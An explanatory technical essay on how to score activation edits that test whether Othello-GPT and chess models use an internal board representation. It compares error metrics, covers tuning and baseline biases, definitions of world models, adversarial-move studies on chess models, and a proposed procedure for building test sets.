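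With C5 erased, the scorer takes only the four highest-ranked of the five old moves. If the model ranks B5 last, B5 is left out and the score is perfect. Otherwise, B5 takes the place of a move that is still legal. If the model ranks the five moves in random order, the average error is 1.6.

Without such luck, an edit that adds $a$ legal moves and removes $r$ gives the unedited model an error of

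$$2\max(a, r) = (a + r) + |a - r|.$$

The null baseline therefore exceeds the number of changed moves whenever an edit adds and removes different numbers of moves. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the gap of about half a move suggests that $a$ and $r$ differ by at least that much on average.

### One edit, six scores

Suppose a researcher flips C4 to black, so that B2, B5, C2, C6 and D3 should be legal. Here are the unedited model's output and three invented outputs after an edit.

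| Output | B2, B5, D3 (each) | C2 | C6 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.20 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Uneven | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| One slip | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Removal only | 0.33 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

The uneven output ranks all five legal moves highest but gives the two newly legal ones little probability. The output with one slip is close to ideal, except that B3 still ranks above C6. In the last output, the edit suppressed the two moves that became illegal but did not add the two that became legal.

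| Measure | No edit | Uneven | One slip | Removal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-N error | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Errors with a 0.01 threshold | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| F1 of the top N | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| KL divergence | 3.0 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 2.1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Probability on legal moves | 60% | 97% | 89% | 99% |

Each of the three edited outputs does best on at least one measure. Top-N error and F1 always rank the outputs the same way on a single case, because F1 equals $1 - \text{error}/(2N)$ when the predicted and legal sets each have N moves. Across cases, however, F1 gives the same errors more weight when fewer moves are legal. Including one wrong move and missing one legal move lowers F1 to 0.5 if two moves are legal, but only to 0.92 if twelve are.

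#### Giving the scorer the number of moves

The top-N error depends only on how the model ranks the moves, and N is set to the number of correct moves. This can make an edit look more successful than it was. After an edit that erases C5, for example, the model might give 21% each to B2, B3, B4 and D3, and 16% to B5, which the edit should have ruled out. The top four moves are all correct, so the error is zero despite the probability left on B5.

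The same thing can happen when an edit adds a move. With a black disc on C6, the model could give C2 a probability of 0.1% and still get a perfect score of zero, if every other move that was illegal on the original board got less. The C4 flip is more demanding because it adds as many moves as it removes. To score zero, the edit has to raise C2 and C6 above B3 and B4.

Lee and colleagues count every move with a probability above 0.01 as a prediction, so they don't need to supply N. Errors no longer have to come in pairs, and the null baseline equals the number of changed moves if the unedited model is accurate. For Li and colleagues' benchmark, this baseline would be about 2.12 instead of 2.68.

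But the threshold can miss errors. The model could give 0.9% to each of ten illegal moves, 9% in total, without being scored as wrong on any of them. The effect of a fixed threshold also depends on how many moves are legal. When two are legal, each should get about 50%, so a legal move could lose almost all of its probability and still count. When twenty are legal, each should get 5%, which is much closer to the threshold.

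#### Comparing whole distributions

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Li and colleagues use it to compare the model's output with a uniform distribution over the legal moves, the ideal output for a model trained on random games. They don't give the formula, but the version in the table is

$$D = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{m \in M} \ln \frac{1/N}{p(m)},$$

where $M$ is the set of legal moves and $p(m)$ is the model's probability for move $m$. Swapping the two distributions would make the result infinite whenever an illegal move had any probability at all.

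This measure penalises the uneven output, which the top-N error scores as perfect. But it gives the same score whether one illegal move has a probability of 10% or ten have 1% each, and a single legal move with almost no probability can dominate the average over many cases. Li and colleagues found similar trends with the top-N error, F1 and KL divergence, so their main result doesn't depend on which of the three they used.

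Cosine similarity, which Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu used to score their board swaps, also depends on the whole output. The table compares each output with a uniform distribution, whereas they compared the model's scores with its own scores in a game that reached the target board. Their version doesn't assume an ideal output, but it requires a known game that leads to the target board. The unedited model already gets 0.60 in the example because three moves are legal on both boards, so a similarity of 0.8 may be a smaller improvement than it appears.

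#### The rate of legal moves

With enough samples, Karvonen's rate of legal chess moves approaches the total probability the model assigns to legal moves. Baldwin's error for whole-board edits in Othello is the total probability assigned to illegal moves, so subtracting it from one gives the corresponding legal-move probability for Othello.

Neither score counts missed moves. A model that put all its probability on B2 would get a perfect score after the C4 flip, and the removal-only output gets 99% despite adding no moves. The chess removal tests share this weakness.

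The top-N error wouldn't solve this problem in chess. Karvonen's models learned from human games, so they can be expected to give poor legal moves almost no probability. The top-N error would count many of those moves as misses even without an edit. Scoring a model on whether it predicts every legal move makes sense only if its training games would lead it to do so.

### Dividing by the baseline

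To compare edits across test sets, researchers can calculate the share of the null-baseline error that each edit removes. Nanda and colleagues' flips removed 96% of the error in their main test (0.10 against a baseline of 2.723) and 94% after move 30 (0.112 against 1.988). Comparing these shares is fairer than comparing the raw errors, because there was less error to remove late in the game.

However, it doesn't make different measures comparable. The removal-only output is no better than the unedited model when scored by top-N error, but it removes 98% of the error when scored by the probability assigned to illegal moves.

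Karvonen's edit reduced the 16-layer model's rate of illegal moves from 59.5% to 8.0%, a fall of 87%. The chess score leaves out missed moves, so we can't conclude that the edit worked less well than the Othello flips that removed 96% of the error. Even comparing Nanda and colleagues' 0.02 for erasures with Lee and colleagues' near-zero errors is uncertain, because one study uses the top N and the other a threshold.

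### How the choice of cases affects the score

Lee and colleagues discard edits that leave the legal moves unchanged, which also raises the null baseline. Suppose 200 of 1,000 edits leave the legal moves unchanged, and the unedited model averages zero errors on those and 3.35 on the other 800. Its average is 2.68 over all 1,000 cases but 3.35 after filtering, so the same edits appear to reduce errors more.

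Filtering also removes evidence of side effects. The rule would exclude Baldwin's flip of A1, which should have changed no legal moves but spoiled the prediction of B4. A test that kept such cases could count the mistake.

An edit that does too little easily passes cases where the moves stay the same, and an edit that does too much is penalized less in cases where the moves change. Averaging the two groups hides both problems, so they need separate scores.

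### How tuning affects the score

Choosing the strength of the edit separately for each case can inflate a score much more. Lee and colleagues' search allows 10 attempts for one square, 100 for two and 1,000 for three. If each attempt succeeded with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 5\%$, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% for one square, 99.4% for two, and practically 100% for three. Combined edits could therefore appear to work better than single ones even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed.

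The real effect must be smaller, because similar strengths usually produce similar outputs. An edit that fails at a strength of 1.25 will often fail at 1.5 too. The formula also doesn't give the size of $p$, and a badly aimed edit might not produce the right set of moves at any strength.

In Karvonen's chess experiments, searching for an intervention strength in each position, instead of using one fixed strength, raised the success rate from 92% to about 98%. If both figures count success in the same way, the search eliminated about three-quarters of the failures.

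Even a fixed strength usually requires some tuning. Karvonen used a strength of 1.5 for the eight-layer model and 2.0 for the 16-layer model, edited a different set of layers in each, and reports the best results from a non-exhaustive search. Success is far less likely to come from luck when one setting is chosen for thousands of positions than when a setting is chosen for each position.

Comparing two methods at the same edit strength is also unfair, because a given strength has different effects in different methods and models, as Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. They instead plot each method's success rate against the normalised distance that its edits move the activation. They also rate whether the edited language model's text is still coherent, and find that successful edits often make it less so.

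A similar check in Othello would separate two kinds of illegal prediction that the usual error counts treat as equivalent. If the model still predicts B3 after the C4 flip, the edit may have been too weak, because B3 was legal on the original board. A prediction such as H8, which is illegal on both boards, is more likely to result from damage caused by the edit.

### Scoring the edit itself

Scores based on moves depend on both whether the edit produced the intended internal board and whether the model used that board to predict its moves. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures the edit on its own, using completeness, the extent to which the intended property changed, and selectivity, the extent to which other properties stayed the same.

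They read these properties with separate validation probes, trained on different data from the probes that guide the edit. This matters because an edit aimed at one probe will naturally produce the intended reading on that probe, and a separately trained probe is less likely to share the first one's quirks.

The formulas use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

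$$\delta(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i |P(i) - Q(i)|.$$

Suppose a researcher wants to give a square new contents $b$. Let $P'$ be the validation probe's distribution for the square after the edit, and let $P^*$ put all its probability on $b$. Completeness is then

$$C = 1 - \delta(P', P^*) = P'(b),$$

which is just the probability that the validation probe gives to the intended contents.

For another square $r$, let $P_r$ and $P_r'$ be the probe's distributions before and after the edit. Its selectivity is

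$$S_r = 1 - \frac{\delta(P_r', P_r)}{m_r}, \qquad m_r = \max\left(1 - \min_i P_r(i),\; \max_i P_r(i)\right).$$

Dividing by $m_r$, the largest shift possible from $P_r$, keeps the score between 0 and 1. The overall selectivity $S$ is the average over all the properties that should stay the same. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores into a measure they call reliability, the harmonic mean:

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}.$$

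An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but almost no completeness. The ordinary average of the two scores would be about 0.5, whereas the harmonic mean is close to 0.

#### The trade-off in language models

Canby and colleagues tested six editing methods on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the verb should be singular because "boy" is singular. They edited the representation of the subject's grammatical number and checked whether the number of the nearby noun, "keys", stayed the same. The results below are for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

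| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Sets a new value with linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Sets a new value by following a gradient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Same, with several kinds of search | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Same as FGSM, in repeated steps | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removes the information | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
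| RLACE | Removes the information | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Stronger edits generally increased completeness and reduced selectivity. No method was reliable at every layer. The gradient methods, which use nonlinear probes, did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in the last three.

INLP and RLACE are meant to remove all information about a property, so that the validation probe assigns every value equal probability. Erasing an Othello disc gives the square a definite new value, "empty", which makes it more like the first four methods. The poor completeness of INLP and RLACE therefore doesn't imply that erasing a disc is unreliable.

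More reliable edits generally had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. However, to disrupt that choice as much as AlterRep did, the gradient methods had to be used at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where they were less selective. A large change in behaviour therefore does not by itself show that an edit was precise.

#### Editing without a probe

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, use the same scores for a method that edits activations without a probe. They change the activation to increase the difference between two of the model's output scores, such as those for "are" and "is". They tune the edits on one part of the data, train the validation probes on another, and keep a third for the final test.

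On the same kind of subject–verb sentences, their method had a reliability of 0.87 on Llama-3-8B and 0.89 on the much smaller Pythia-70M, compared with 0.77 and 0.49 for AlterRep. In one of the other grammar tests, however, their method's selectivity on Llama was only 0.47, and its reliability was 0.63, compared with 0.96 for FGSM.

Khorasani and colleagues' results also show how much selectivity depends on which properties researchers monitor. In one test with reflexive pronouns, all four methods had a selectivity of exactly 1 on both models. The monitored property was the type of preposition near the verb, which may hardly vary in those sentences. If so, the validation probe could give the same output whatever the edit did.

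For board games, this method would answer a different question from the usual tests. A researcher could raise the model's scores for C2 and C6 and lower those for B3 and B4 without making the model represent a new board. Since the edit targets those moves directly, getting them right would not be evidence that the model uses a board.

#### Both scores on one Othello edit

Baldwin's A1 edit shows how completeness and selectivity would work in Othello. Baldwin doesn't report the probabilities needed to calculate either score, so the example below uses hypothetical readings from a validation probe.

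| Square | Reading | Black | White | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | After the edit | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B2 | Before the edit | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| B2 | After the edit | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Completeness is the probability of a black disc on A1, which is 0.98. For B2, the total variation distance is 0.89 and the largest possible shift is 0.99, so its selectivity is $1 - 0.89/0.99 = 0.10$.

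If the other 62 squares don't change, the average selectivity is still 0.99 and the reliability is 0.98. Both scores look nearly perfect, even though the edit flipped a second disc and spoiled the prediction of a legal move. Averaging only over A1's three neighbours lowers the selectivity to 0.70 and the reliability to 0.82. Using the worst square alone gives a reliability of 0.18.

An average over the whole board understates the errors in an Othello edit, where one wrong disc can change several moves. The lowest selectivity of any square, or the number of squares the probe reads differently after the edit, would show these errors more clearly. Researchers would also have to take these measurements at later layers, because a disc can revert after the edited layer.

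## Does a passed test show that the model uses a board in ordinary play?

A passed test shows that Othello-GPT's later layers can work out legal moves from a board that researchers have put into the activations. We need a further argument to conclude that they do the same in an ordinary game, when the model computes the board itself and nobody edits the activations.

A passed test makes it likely that the board contributes to the model's predictions in ordinary play. Training adjusted the model's weights only on real games, and only in ways that improved its predictions there. If the board played no part in those predictions, nothing in training would have connected it to the moves, let alone so well that the model predicts the right moves after almost any single-disc edit. An unused connection could arise by accident, but it is hard to see how such a connection could encode the flanking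 rule. The test does not show how much the board contributes, or whether other mechanisms contribute as well.

### What counts as a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give a formal definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. They split the network at some layer, so that a function $f_1$ turns the transcript into activations and a function $f_2$ turns the activations into a prediction. Let $\omega$ be a game and $\alpha(\omega)$ its transcript. The activations contain a world model if a simple function $g$ maps them to a simple description of the game, $\varphi_1(\omega)$:

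$$g(f_1(\alpha(\omega))) = \varphi_1(\omega).$$

For Othello-GPT, $g$ is the linear probe and $\varphi_1(\omega)$ is the contents of the 64 squares. Researchers have to decide in advance what counts as a simple $g$, because a complicated enough $g$ could itself compute the board from any activation that preserved the moves. Further conditions exclude trivial cases and connect the board to the output.

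| Condition | What it requires of Othello-GPT | Can an edit establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A simple probe reads the board from the activations | No, this takes probing |
| Learned | No equally simple function reads the board from the transcript | No |
| Emergent | No equally simple function reads the board from the predicted moves | No |
| Causal | The board that the probe reads determines some aspect of the prediction, such as which moves rank highest | Yes, for the boards tested |
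| Causally complete | The board determines the whole prediction | No |

Othello-GPT appears to meet the "learned" condition. Garg trained probes on a summary of the moves that leaves out flips, and then on the summary and the activations together. Adding the activations raised accuracy by 18 percentage points when the labels were relative, but made no difference when the labels were black and white.

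The "emergent" condition is easier to check because many boards allow the same moves. After C4, C3, E6, C5, moving the black disc from E6 to F6 leaves Black's five legal moves unchanged, so a list of those moves doesn't determine where the disc is.

To state the causal condition, let $z$ be the activations, $h$ a function that picks out the highest-ranked moves, and $\varphi_2$ a function that applies the rules of Othello to a board. Then

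$$h(f_2(z)) = \varphi_2(g(z)).$$

This equation will almost certainly hold on activations from real games, whether or not $f_2$ uses the board, because the model and the probe are both nearly always right. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore want to test it on activations that no transcript produces. An edit creates such an activation by changing $g(z)$ to a board that the transcript doesn't lead to.

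However, the usual edits don't test a second consequence of the equation. If the highest-ranked moves depend only on the board, changing everything else in the activations should not change those moves. Baldwin's whole-board replacement came closest to testing this, because it erased everything at the latest move that the probe doesn't read. The predictions followed the inserted board, but the probabilities were uneven.

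Causal completeness is an even stronger claim, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg don't make for Othello-GPT. In an appendix they accept that the model also uses "a variety of brittle heuristics". They allow the equations to hold approximately, in which case the world model explains only part of the model's behaviour.

### Is there a second copy of the board?

If the activations held two copies of the board and the probe found only one, the later layers might normally use the other. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for a second copy by deleting the first. They trained a linear probe for each square on activations after the sixth layer from 50,000 games, and the probes reached 99.4% accuracy on 10,000 other games.

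A probe with three possible answers depends on only two directions, which are differences between its three weight vectors. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same plane, the ablation is

$$x' = x - (v_1 \cdot x)\,v_1 - (v_2 \cdot x)\,v_2.$$

Singh and colleagues then trained a new probe on the ablated activations. Its accuracy was 33%, no better than guessing at random among three answers, and they concluded that the board representation is unique.

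An accuracy of 33% is oddly low. Always answering "empty" gives about 53%, according to Li and colleagues, and Nanda and colleagues got 61.8% by choosing each square's most likely contents at that point in the game. A probe that had learned nothing about the position should therefore still have beaten 33%. Singh and colleagues may have averaged the accuracy over the three kinds of contents, in which case chance would be 33%, or the new probe may not have trained properly. If they removed the directions for only one square at a time, even an averaged score should have been somewhat higher, because the surrounding discs give a clue to the square's contents.

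Even if the figure is right, it doesn't rule out every kind of second copy. Suppose two numbers in the activation both equal $s$, which is +1 when D4 is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours". A probe that weights them equally has the direction $(1, 1)$, and removing that direction turns $(s, s)$ into $(0, 0)$. This erases both copies, although a later layer could have read either one alone. That matters little for the editing experiments, since adding a multiple of $(1, 1)$ would change both copies too. A copy that the edit leaves untouched would be more worrying, and the ablation checks for one only among linear copies at one layer.

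Singh and colleagues report the ablation's effect on the probe but not on the model's move predictions. A more direct test of whether the model needs this board representation in ordinary play would be to remove the directions for all 64 squares and count illegal predictions.

### Late games, where the moves come first

If Othello-GPT computes its moves from its representation of the board, that representation should be complete at an earlier layer than the moves are. To check this, Nanda and colleagues used a probe to read the board at each layer, and applied the model's final prediction step to the same layer's activation to see which moves ranked highest. From about move 30, the model sometimes ranks all the legal moves highest at an earlier layer than the one where the probe gets all 64 squares right. This becomes more common towards the end of the game.

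The comparison sets a somewhat stricter standard for the board than for the moves. If a probe is right on 99% of squares and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 right only 53% of the time. Ranking the moves also gets easier as the board fills. With four empty squares, three of them legal moves, choosing three empty squares at random would give the right three a quarter of the time. But Nanda and colleagues also tried looser criteria, requiring only 90% of the squares to be right, or only those that make each legal move playable, and the moves were still often right before the board was.

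They suggest that the model has several circuits, parts of the network that each carry out one computation. Late in the game, a simple circuit might combine whether a square is empty with a feature such as whether it is surrounded by the current player's own discs. This would often give the right answer because most of the remaining squares are legal moves.

Yet edits work almost as well in these positions as in the game as a whole. If a shortcut ignored the edited directions and determined the output, the model would have kept predicting the old moves. There are at least two other possibilities. The early layers might make a rough prediction that later layers correct using the board, as Nanda and colleagues also propose. Or the shortcut might itself read individual squares from the same directions as the probe. Nanda and colleagues edited every layer, so the edit would have changed that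 shortcut's input too.

Editing only the layers after the move predictions have settled could help separate these explanations. If the predictions changed to fit the new board, later layers must be recomputing them. If they didn't change, the result would be ambiguous, since late edits can fail just because too few layers remain.

### Neurons that check one line at a time

The model may also use the shortcuts earlier in the game. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, studied individual neurons in the model's MLP layers. Their best guess was that the model computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small area, though they could not rule out that it also uses a single compact algorithm.

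One neuron in the second layer, for example, responds when A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, and pushes the represented state of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to the player who moved. This is often right, but the move on A4 might have flanked discs only along a diagonal, leaving B4 and C4 unchanged. Other neurons would then have to cancel the mistake.

A commenter on the post argued that such a collection might be close to the best this kind of network can do. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it cannot replay the game one move per layer and has to combine evidence from many moves at once.

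Singh and colleagues measured how common rule-like neurons are. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the neuron's activation from the contents of each square, the latest move and the discs that move flipped. In the sixth layer, trees at most four questions deep explained over 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

They then switched off neurons in ordinary positions, without editing the board. For each playable square, they chose two lines that could make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They zeroed the activations of the neurons whose trees matched the first line. If those neurons detect legal moves along that line, the model's prediction of the move should get worse when only the first line makes it legal, and much less so when only the second does.

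| Effect on the move, for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 | Legal by the matching line | Legal by the other line |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original probability | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Fell below 1% of its original probability | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |

The effect is specific to the line but incomplete. In about two-thirds of cases, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability without the neurons thought to support it. Singh and colleagues infer that the model has other ways of predicting these moves.

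These results are consistent with the model using a board, because the rules are about what squares contain. A tree for B5 might require B5 to be empty, C5 to be "yours" and D5 to be "mine". Trees that used the probe's readings instead of the true board did about equally well. These results are some of the best evidence that the model uses the board when nobody has edited it, because they show both what the neurons respond to and what happens to ordinary predictions without them.

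Local rules for reading the board can also be exact. The flanking rule can be written as 960 local patterns, one for each combination of playable square, direction and length of line. One MLP has more than twice as many neurons, so a layer could in principle give each pattern its own neuron and apply the rule exactly. Singh and colleagues' trees would miss many of these neurons, because the 428 patterns with three or more flanked discs each need at least five conditions, although such long lines are less common in play.

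An edit can't distinguish a general flanking rule from a complete set of local ones. If a researcher flips D5 to white in the four-move example, B5 stays legal because the line now ends at E5. A neuron for the shorter line would switch off, one for the longer line would switch on, and the model would pass. Missing or unreliable rules would cause errors only on boards that depend on them, so a low average error could hide failures on rare patterns.

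### Chess models under attack

Balogh and Jelasity reach a much more negative conclusion in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 chess models on six sets of games, three random and three played by people or chess engines. Half of the models learned to predict the next token, and the other half learned the distribution of legal next tokens. Half of each group was also trained so that a linear probe could read the board.

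Opponent programs then played White against each model, using only legal moves, and won if the model's most likely reply was illegal. The strongest opponent searched for the move after which the model would assign the most probability to a single illegal reply. It won at least 97% of games against every model trained on random games, including some whose moves were legal more than 99.8% of the time in ordinary test games. Against the standard next-token model trained on 16 million human games, it won nearly 40% of games, and 86% when each side began with 30 random moves.

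For the standard model trained on 10 million random games, about half of these failures were wrong predictions that the game had ended rather than mistakes about the board.

#### The evidence against a causal role

Another opponent chose the moves that most increased the probe's error. These moves should have been damaging if the model relied on the board that the probe reads. They misled the probe, but against the same model they succeeded in only 54% of games, compared with 67% for random moves.

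Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether the illegal replies would have been legal on the board the probe read. For models trained on the larger sets of games, only 2% to 19% would have been. (Their text describes this ratio the other way round, but only this reading fits their conclusion.) So the models were mostly not making legal moves on a mistaken board.

They measured agreement more generally by comparing sets of moves. If $A$ is the set of moves legal on the probe's board and $B$ the set to which the model gives a probability of at least 1%, their agreement is

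$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The probe's board and the model's predictions consistently differed in how well they matched the true legal moves. The difference was largest for next-token models trained jointly with a probe. In those models, the probe's board gave the right moves almost every time, while the model's own set of moves agreed with them much less.

Finally, Balogh and Jelasity computed two gradients at the last layer, one for the probe's error and one for the error in predicting the next token. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activation would increase that error fastest. The average cosine distance between them was 0.966 to 1.000, where 1 means perpendicular. They conclude that the two tasks use independent parts of the activation, and that the board has no causal role in most of their models.

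#### Why this is weaker than it looks

All their probes read the last layer, where edits were already known to have almost no effect, even in models that respond well to edits in the middle layers. A model that used the board would have finished using it by the last layer, and the board could remain in the activation without affecting the next token. The gradients at this layer could therefore be perpendicular whether or not the model uses the board.

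Gradients are also a poor guide to where information is. For a linear probe, the gradient of the error is

$$\sum_s \sum_c \big(p_s(c \mid x) - y_s(c)\big)\, w_{s,c},$$

where $y_s(c)$ is 1 if square $s$ really contains $c$ and 0 otherwise. Squares that the probe reads correctly and confidently contribute almost nothing. The result depends mainly on the few squares it gets wrong, which may have nothing to do with the next move.

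The weak attack has a similar explanation. The model needs only one legal reply, and it can misread a rook in the corner and still make a legal pawn move on the other side of the board. The most common kinds of illegal reply included trying to move a piece that was blocked or that could not answer a check. A model that represents the board perfectly could still make these mistakes if it has not fully learned the rules.

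Models trained on good games should also show low agreement between sets of moves, because they learn to give bad legal moves little probability. The 1% threshold could even penalise a perfect model. The distribution objective first divides probability evenly among the pieces that can move, then among the chosen piece's destinations. If ten pieces can move and one is a queen with 15 destinations, each queen move gets 0.67%. If Balogh and Jelasity apply the threshold to whole moves, all 15 of these legal moves count as missing.

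They did not edit any activations, but Karvonen did, in models trained on the same collection of human games. After an edit removed a piece, a small share of the models' moves were legal only because that piece was gone. This is direct evidence of a modest causal role in the middle layers.

Their result for the next-token model trained jointly with a probe on 10 million random games is harder to answer. The probe decoded the board with almost perfect accuracy, yet the strongest attack still succeeded 97.6% of the time. An accurate, readable board in the activations therefore does not guarantee legal moves.

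### Different games, same board

The attacks extend earlier behavioural tests, which don't use the activations. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider systems with a finite number of states, such as board games, logic puzzles and street maps. Their tests build on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which implies that two sequences lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations, however long.

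The Othello games C4, C3, D3 and D3, C3, C4 reach the same board, with black discs on C4, D3, D4, D5 and E4, white discs on C3 and E5, and White to move. White can play C5 or E3, and the same continuations are legal after either game. A model that predicts from the board should therefore make the same predictions after both transcripts. It should also distinguish between transcripts that lead to different boards, even if those boards allow the same next moves and their legal moves differ only several moves later. A model can fail in either way and still have high next-move accuracy.

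The models that Vafa and colleagues tested did well on existing measures, but the new measures revealed problems. As Cao and colleagues summarise the results, the Othello model trained on championship games accepts a move after one opening and rejects it after another that leads to the same board. If even a small fraction of its moves are replaced with other legal ones, most of the games it produces become invalid. The Othello model trained on random games does not have these problems.

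This fits the poor results of early attempts to edit an Othello model trained on human games. Passing the test with one Othello-GPT is therefore not evidence about another trained on different games.

In later work, Yuan and Søgaard asked seven models to produce two moves in a row. After training on the full set of random games, the models had error rates between 2.8% and 5.5%. If the second move had been as reliable as the first, the rates would have stayed below 0.2%.

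Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, make a related point about models that control simulated physical systems. They require a faithful model to represent the state and also to update it correctly. If $r$ encodes a state $s$ as activations, $f$ is the real effect of an action $a$ and $\hat f$ the effect the model predicts, then

$$\hat f(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)).$$

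One demonstration added noise to the predicted updates for a pole balanced on a cart. Probes still decoded the state perfectly, but control got worse. Othello-GPT has no separate update step, because it works out each board from the whole transcript. The analogous test would be to flip a disc, add the next move to the transcript and see whether the flip still affects the move after that. The usual scores cover only the first prediction, so they don't measure this.

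### Do different models learn the same thing?

Yuan and Søgaard also compared activations across models without using edits or board labels. They looked for a linear map from one model's final activations to another's on the same kinds of games. In the supervised version, they fitted the map to pairs of activations from the same point in the same game. In the unsupervised version, they had no pairs, so they trained the map to produce activations that a second network could not distinguish from the target model's, and then refined the match.

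Across seven pairs of models, the average cosine similarity after unsupervised mapping ranged from 72.6% to 97.2%. Yuan and Søgaard regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than probing provides. The method does avoid one weakness of probes, because researchers don't have to decide in advance whether to look for "black" or "mine".

But the models may share something other than a board. They all received the same kinds of transcripts, so their activations could match because they record which squares have been played or how far the game has gone. The activations also come from the final layer, where similar predictions would make them similar. Most importantly, the models in this comparison were trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games 27% to 38% of their top moves were illegal. Models can evidently align well without tracking the board accurately, so alignment is weak evidence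 that they use one.

### Steering, using and determining

A simple scoring rule shows how much a passed test leaves open. Suppose the model gives each move a score made of two parts:

$$\text{score}(m) = a\,L_{\text{board}}(m) + b\,L_{\text{history}}(m).$$

Here $L_{\text{board}}$ is 1 if the move is legal on the internal board and 0 otherwise, and $L_{\text{history}}$ is 1 if the move is legal according to a separate calculation from the move history and 0 otherwise. In ordinary play the two agree, so legal moves score $a + b$ and illegal moves score 0 for any $a$ and $b$.

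Suppose a researcher flips C4 in the four-move example. B2, B5 and D3 are legal by both calculations and score $a + b$. The newly legal C2 and C6 score $a$, while B3 and B4, which should now be illegal, score $b$. The top-N error is therefore zero whenever $a > b$. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.4$, the model passes even though the history supplies 40% of every legal move's score in ordinary play. If the edit doubles the strength of the board signal, the model passes even with $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.6$.

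The board can steer the moves as long as $a$ is above zero, and the Othello edits establish this well beyond reasonable doubt. Whether the board normally steers the moves in unedited games is a separate question. For models trained on random games, the argument from training and the line-checking neurons make it very likely that it does, at least until the late game. The case is weaker for models trained on human games.

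The board alone determines the moves only if $b = 0$. Passing a test scored by top-N error cannot show that $b = 0$, and the early appearance of correct moves in late games is evidence against it.

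## How should a new test set be built?

Existing test sets often vary several things at once. Reachable and unreachable cases may come from different stages of the game, and flips and erasures may change different numbers of legal moves. A better test set would vary one factor and hold everything else fixed.

The outline below gives the whole procedure. Steps marked "published" follow existing studies, many of which examine language models rather than board games. Steps marked "new" are suggestions with no obvious precedent in the Othello or chess work.

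```
 1 published  Collect games that neither the model nor any probe trained on.
 2 published  Split them by game into a tuning set and a test set.
 3 new        From each game, take one transcript T, stopped at a random move.
              B = its board, L = the legal moves on B.
 4 new        List the possible edits. For each edited board B':
                L' = legal moves on B'
                N  = size of L'
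                a  = moves in L' but not L
                r  = moves in L but not L'
 5 new        Look for a legal transcript T' that ends in B',
              with the same player to move.
                found: reachable    ruled out: unreachable    neither: undecided
 6 new        Sort cases by edit, number of squares, reachability and stage.
 7 new        Between groups to be compared, match cases on N, a and r.
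 8 published  Choose edit strength and layers on the tuning set, then fix them.
 9 published  Run each test case unedited, edited, and with the controls.
10 published  For reachable cases, also run the unedited model on T'.
11 new        Add one more move to T and score the next prediction.
12 published  Report each group separately, with its uncertainty.
```

### Games that are new to the model and the probe

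Li and colleagues split their probe data by position, so the probe could be trained on one position and tested on another from the same game. Nanda and colleagues split theirs by game, with 3.5 million games for training, 512 for deciding when to stop training and 1,000 for testing. Splitting by game is safer, and it takes little extra work with random games because a program can generate as many as needed.

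The cases used to tune an edit must also be separate from those used to test it, as a study of a different kind of model shows. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited three models that predict the next frames of a video game or a simulated cart and pole. They fitted ten kinds of edit to each model on each of three tasks, which gave 90 combinations, and chose settings on validation data. On new episodes, 68 of the 90 did worse than they had in validation, and 25 went from helping to doing harm. Yao and colleagues would have missed these drops if they had chosen and scored the edits on the same episodes. They had only 8 to 18 training episodes or levels per task, so Othello probes trained on millions of games should transfer better.

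A new game can still contain positions from the training set. There are only 244 legal transcripts of four moves and about 24.6 million of ten, so a new random game will usually share its first ten moves with one of the model's 20 million training games. Success early in the game therefore can't rule out memorisation, even if every test game is excluded from the training set.

Taking one case per game keeps the cases independent. Several cases from one game would share most of their moves and could all fail for the same reason.

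### Filling and matching the groups

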